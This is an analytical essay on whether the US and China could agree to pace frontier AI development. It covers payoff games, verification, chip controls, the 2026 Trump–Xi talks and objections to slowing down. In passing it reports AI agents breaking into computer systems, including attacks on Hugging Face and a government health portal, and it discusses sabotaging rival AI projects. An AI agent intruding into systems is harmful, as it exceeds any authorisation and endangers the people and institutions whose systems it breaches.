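Each additional developer makes an agreement harder to trust. In the two-country game with c = 5, a country chooses care if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too. If the same payoffs apply to a developer with several rivals, and one rival's cheating is enough to bring back the full danger, the developer chooses care only if it is more than 60 percent confident that all of them will comply. It would choose care with one rival that is 90 percent likely to comply, but it would race with five such rivals acting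 independently, because the chance that all five comply is only 59 percent.

Nobody can monitor or take back every copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. An agreement that limited training but not publication could therefore leave dangerous models in the hands of people who never signed it. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Researchers could help by developing safeguards that still work after someone modifies a model, but until they succeed, governments will have to choose between allowing open publication and controlling access.

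Other countries would matter more as the leading countries slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They propose attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and turning to economic sanctions if that fails.

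China has AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships could help bring those countries into an agreement, or they could give Chinese developers places to work outside it. Anti-money-laundering work, Wagman's former field, offers a precedent for dealing with holdouts. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls against money laundering. Being listed makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business in a country.

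### What the US and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first under the Trump administration. In September they met in Washington and established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government announced both measures in nearly the same words, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The two presidents did not agree to limit AI development.

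Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the US was far ahead (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*). His two accounts of China's position are hard to reconcile, and neither is good evidence of what China would accept.

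An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. In the US, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Engineers can supply logs that show where an agent came from, but governments would have to decide when to admit that it was theirs.

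Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency, which reported only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control.

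An agreement about who orders an attack would not slow the development of AI. Bessent said that the US "must stay ahead". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd, 2026, The Epoch Times), but added that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Reddy also considers limits on capability unlikely. He sees incident reporting as the most feasible form of cooperation, and common testing methods as another possibility. A shared test for dangerous hacking abilities would be useful even without a limit, and negotiators would need such a test to set one.

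### Why the country that is behind would join

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US to threaten to hold back China's AI development, then give up that threat in exchange for mutual pacing.

The two-country game can show how such a trade might work. Suppose the winner gets 12, the loser gets 2, and racing subtracts 2 from each country's payoff. China has a 40 percent chance of winning a race. If both countries pace themselves, which preserves the American lead, China's chance falls to 10 percent. If the US throttles China and both race, China's chance is 15 percent.

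| Outcome | China can expect | The US can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 4 | 6 |
| Both race and the US throttles China | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Both pace and the US keeps its lead | 3 | 11 |
| Both pace and the winner gives the loser 2 points | 4.6 | 9.4 |

China prefers the race, with a payoff of 4, to a pacing deal that preserves the American lead, with a payoff of 3. A credible threat of throttling reverses this preference because it reduces China's payoff from racing to 1.5. An offer to share the gains would also make China prefer a deal, and both countries would do better under it than in an ordinary race. Throttling also raises the payoff the US can expect if there is no deal, from 6 to 8.5, which gives the US less reason to make one.

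These numbers show only whether each country prefers a deal to a race. They leave out the temptation to cheat and are valid only if both sides agree on who is likely to win. Trump says the US leads by a lot, while Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say the US wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each country believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 8 points from racing. Pacing produces only 14 points in total, so no split can satisfy both. Shared measurements of capability could correct such overconfidence, which is a good reason to develop them even if perplexity makes a poor limit.

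The US has already carried out part of the threat. On November 16 it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that China could buy under license. Bessent said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. Lifting the restrictions could be a valuable offer if he is right, but the offer will lose value each year if Chinese commentators are right that restrictions speed up self-sufficiency.

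China can also apply pressure. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions. China also controls exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium. An American threat meant to get China to negotiate could therefore start a trade war instead, and it could convince Beijing that the US wants to win the race rather than slow it. The US would have to say clearly what China could do to have the restrictions lifted, and lift them when China did it.

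### Responding to cheating

Renewed chip restrictions would punish a country slowly, because it could keep using the chips it already had. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a faster response called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the rival's project. The state could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers.

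This deterrent needs no treaty, and unlike throttling, it is available to the country that is behind. But sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does, whereas nuclear retaliation can come after an attack. A state would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial training. This is the same verification problem, but a mistake would have far worse consequences.

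In the earlier example of two states with obedient AI, a state that cheated got 9 points if nobody caught it, and 3 fewer if the other state detected the violation and raced. Suppose the other state also imposes an extra penalty. The table shows how reliably the other state must detect cheating to deter it, with and without false alarms.

| Extra penalty | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 10% false alarms | Honest state's payoff, 10% false alarms |
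|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 80% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 33% | 45% | 6.3 |
| 7 | 20% | 31% | 5.9 |

A severe penalty can make up for poor detection, but an honest state also suffers it when wrongly accused. With the largest penalty, an honest state expects 5.9 from complying, less than the 6 it would get if both states raced openly, so it would refuse to join. More accurate monitoring therefore lets states rely on milder punishments, which is one of the most useful things technical work could contribute.

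Even perfect monitoring could not make a government respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues propose governing their treaty through an executive council, with the US and China as its first members, that could decide quickly about new algorithms or changes to the limits. But if either country cheated, the other would have to act against a nuclear power with little help from the council. Threatening a smaller state with sanctions would be much easier. A series of agreed steps, from a demand for an explanation to trade restrictions, would at least let the accused country correct a mistake before the dispute became dangerous.

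### The case against slowing down

Opponents fear that the US would give up a lead it needs for its own defense. Bessent argues that Chinese models are behind AI-based attacks and that American developers provide the best protection by staying at the frontier. He overstates the Chinese role, since agents built with OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and, according to Australia, broke into a government health portal. His concern still applies to a limit that only careful countries obey, because attackers' tools would keep improving while defenders' tools did not. Advocates of pacing can reply that defenders could keep using existing models, and that Fist and colleagues would move resources toward such uses.

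Whether the US would lose its lead under an agreement depends on the agreement's form. A common ceiling, such as MIRI's, lets the country behind catch up, and Scher and colleagues admit that the US would lose its lead. An equal reduction in speed preserves more of the gap, so China is likely to refuse it. Engineers can design either rule, but the two governments would still argue over relative power.

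Limits could also protect today's largest companies, because a rich company can afford outside audits and long safety reviews more easily than a new one can. Wagman accepts that people may reasonably suspect the motives of leading companies that ask for a slowdown. The effect on competition depends largely on the agreement's design. A capability ceiling binds the leader first and gives challengers time to catch up, whereas a costly license for every developer keeps challengers out. An agreement could avoid much of the problem by exempting models far below the frontier, though the exemption would have to shrink as better algorithms made small models more dangerous.

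The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. In 2026, Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they did not explain how to stop everyone else. Under MIRI's treaty, for example, intelligence agencies and police would look for groups of chips worth about $500,000, and officials would decide which AI research was illegal. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or foreign competitors.

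Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the race creates more, because its winner could have overwhelming power. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near and a lead in AI can last, but much weaker if Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon copy every advance. Narrower monitoring would reduce the risk of authoritarianism, because a device that reports only whether a chip exceeded a limit gives officials less information to abuse than one that records what every customer does. But engineers cannot stop a government from demanding the more intrusive device, so courts and legislatures would have to restrict its use.

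A slowdown would also delay benefits such as medical discoveries, and some people would die before those discoveries could help them. Trump has said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Even Fist and colleagues, who want the government to prepare for pacing, are not certain that it would do more good than harm, partly because officials might carry it out badly. They recommend measures that would be worthwhile anyway, such as better reporting and research on verification. They also fear that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to cruder rules, such as broad bans on new data centers.

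The downsides of a slowdown grow with its length, and MIRI's slowdown could last for decades. Pachocki's would end when monitoring reached a milestone, but a vague milestone could keep a limit in place long after the danger had passed, or let developers declare success too early. Alignment researchers could define tests for lifting the limit and work toward passing them. The parties would have to decide in advance who judges the results, and what happens if the US is satisfied and China is not.
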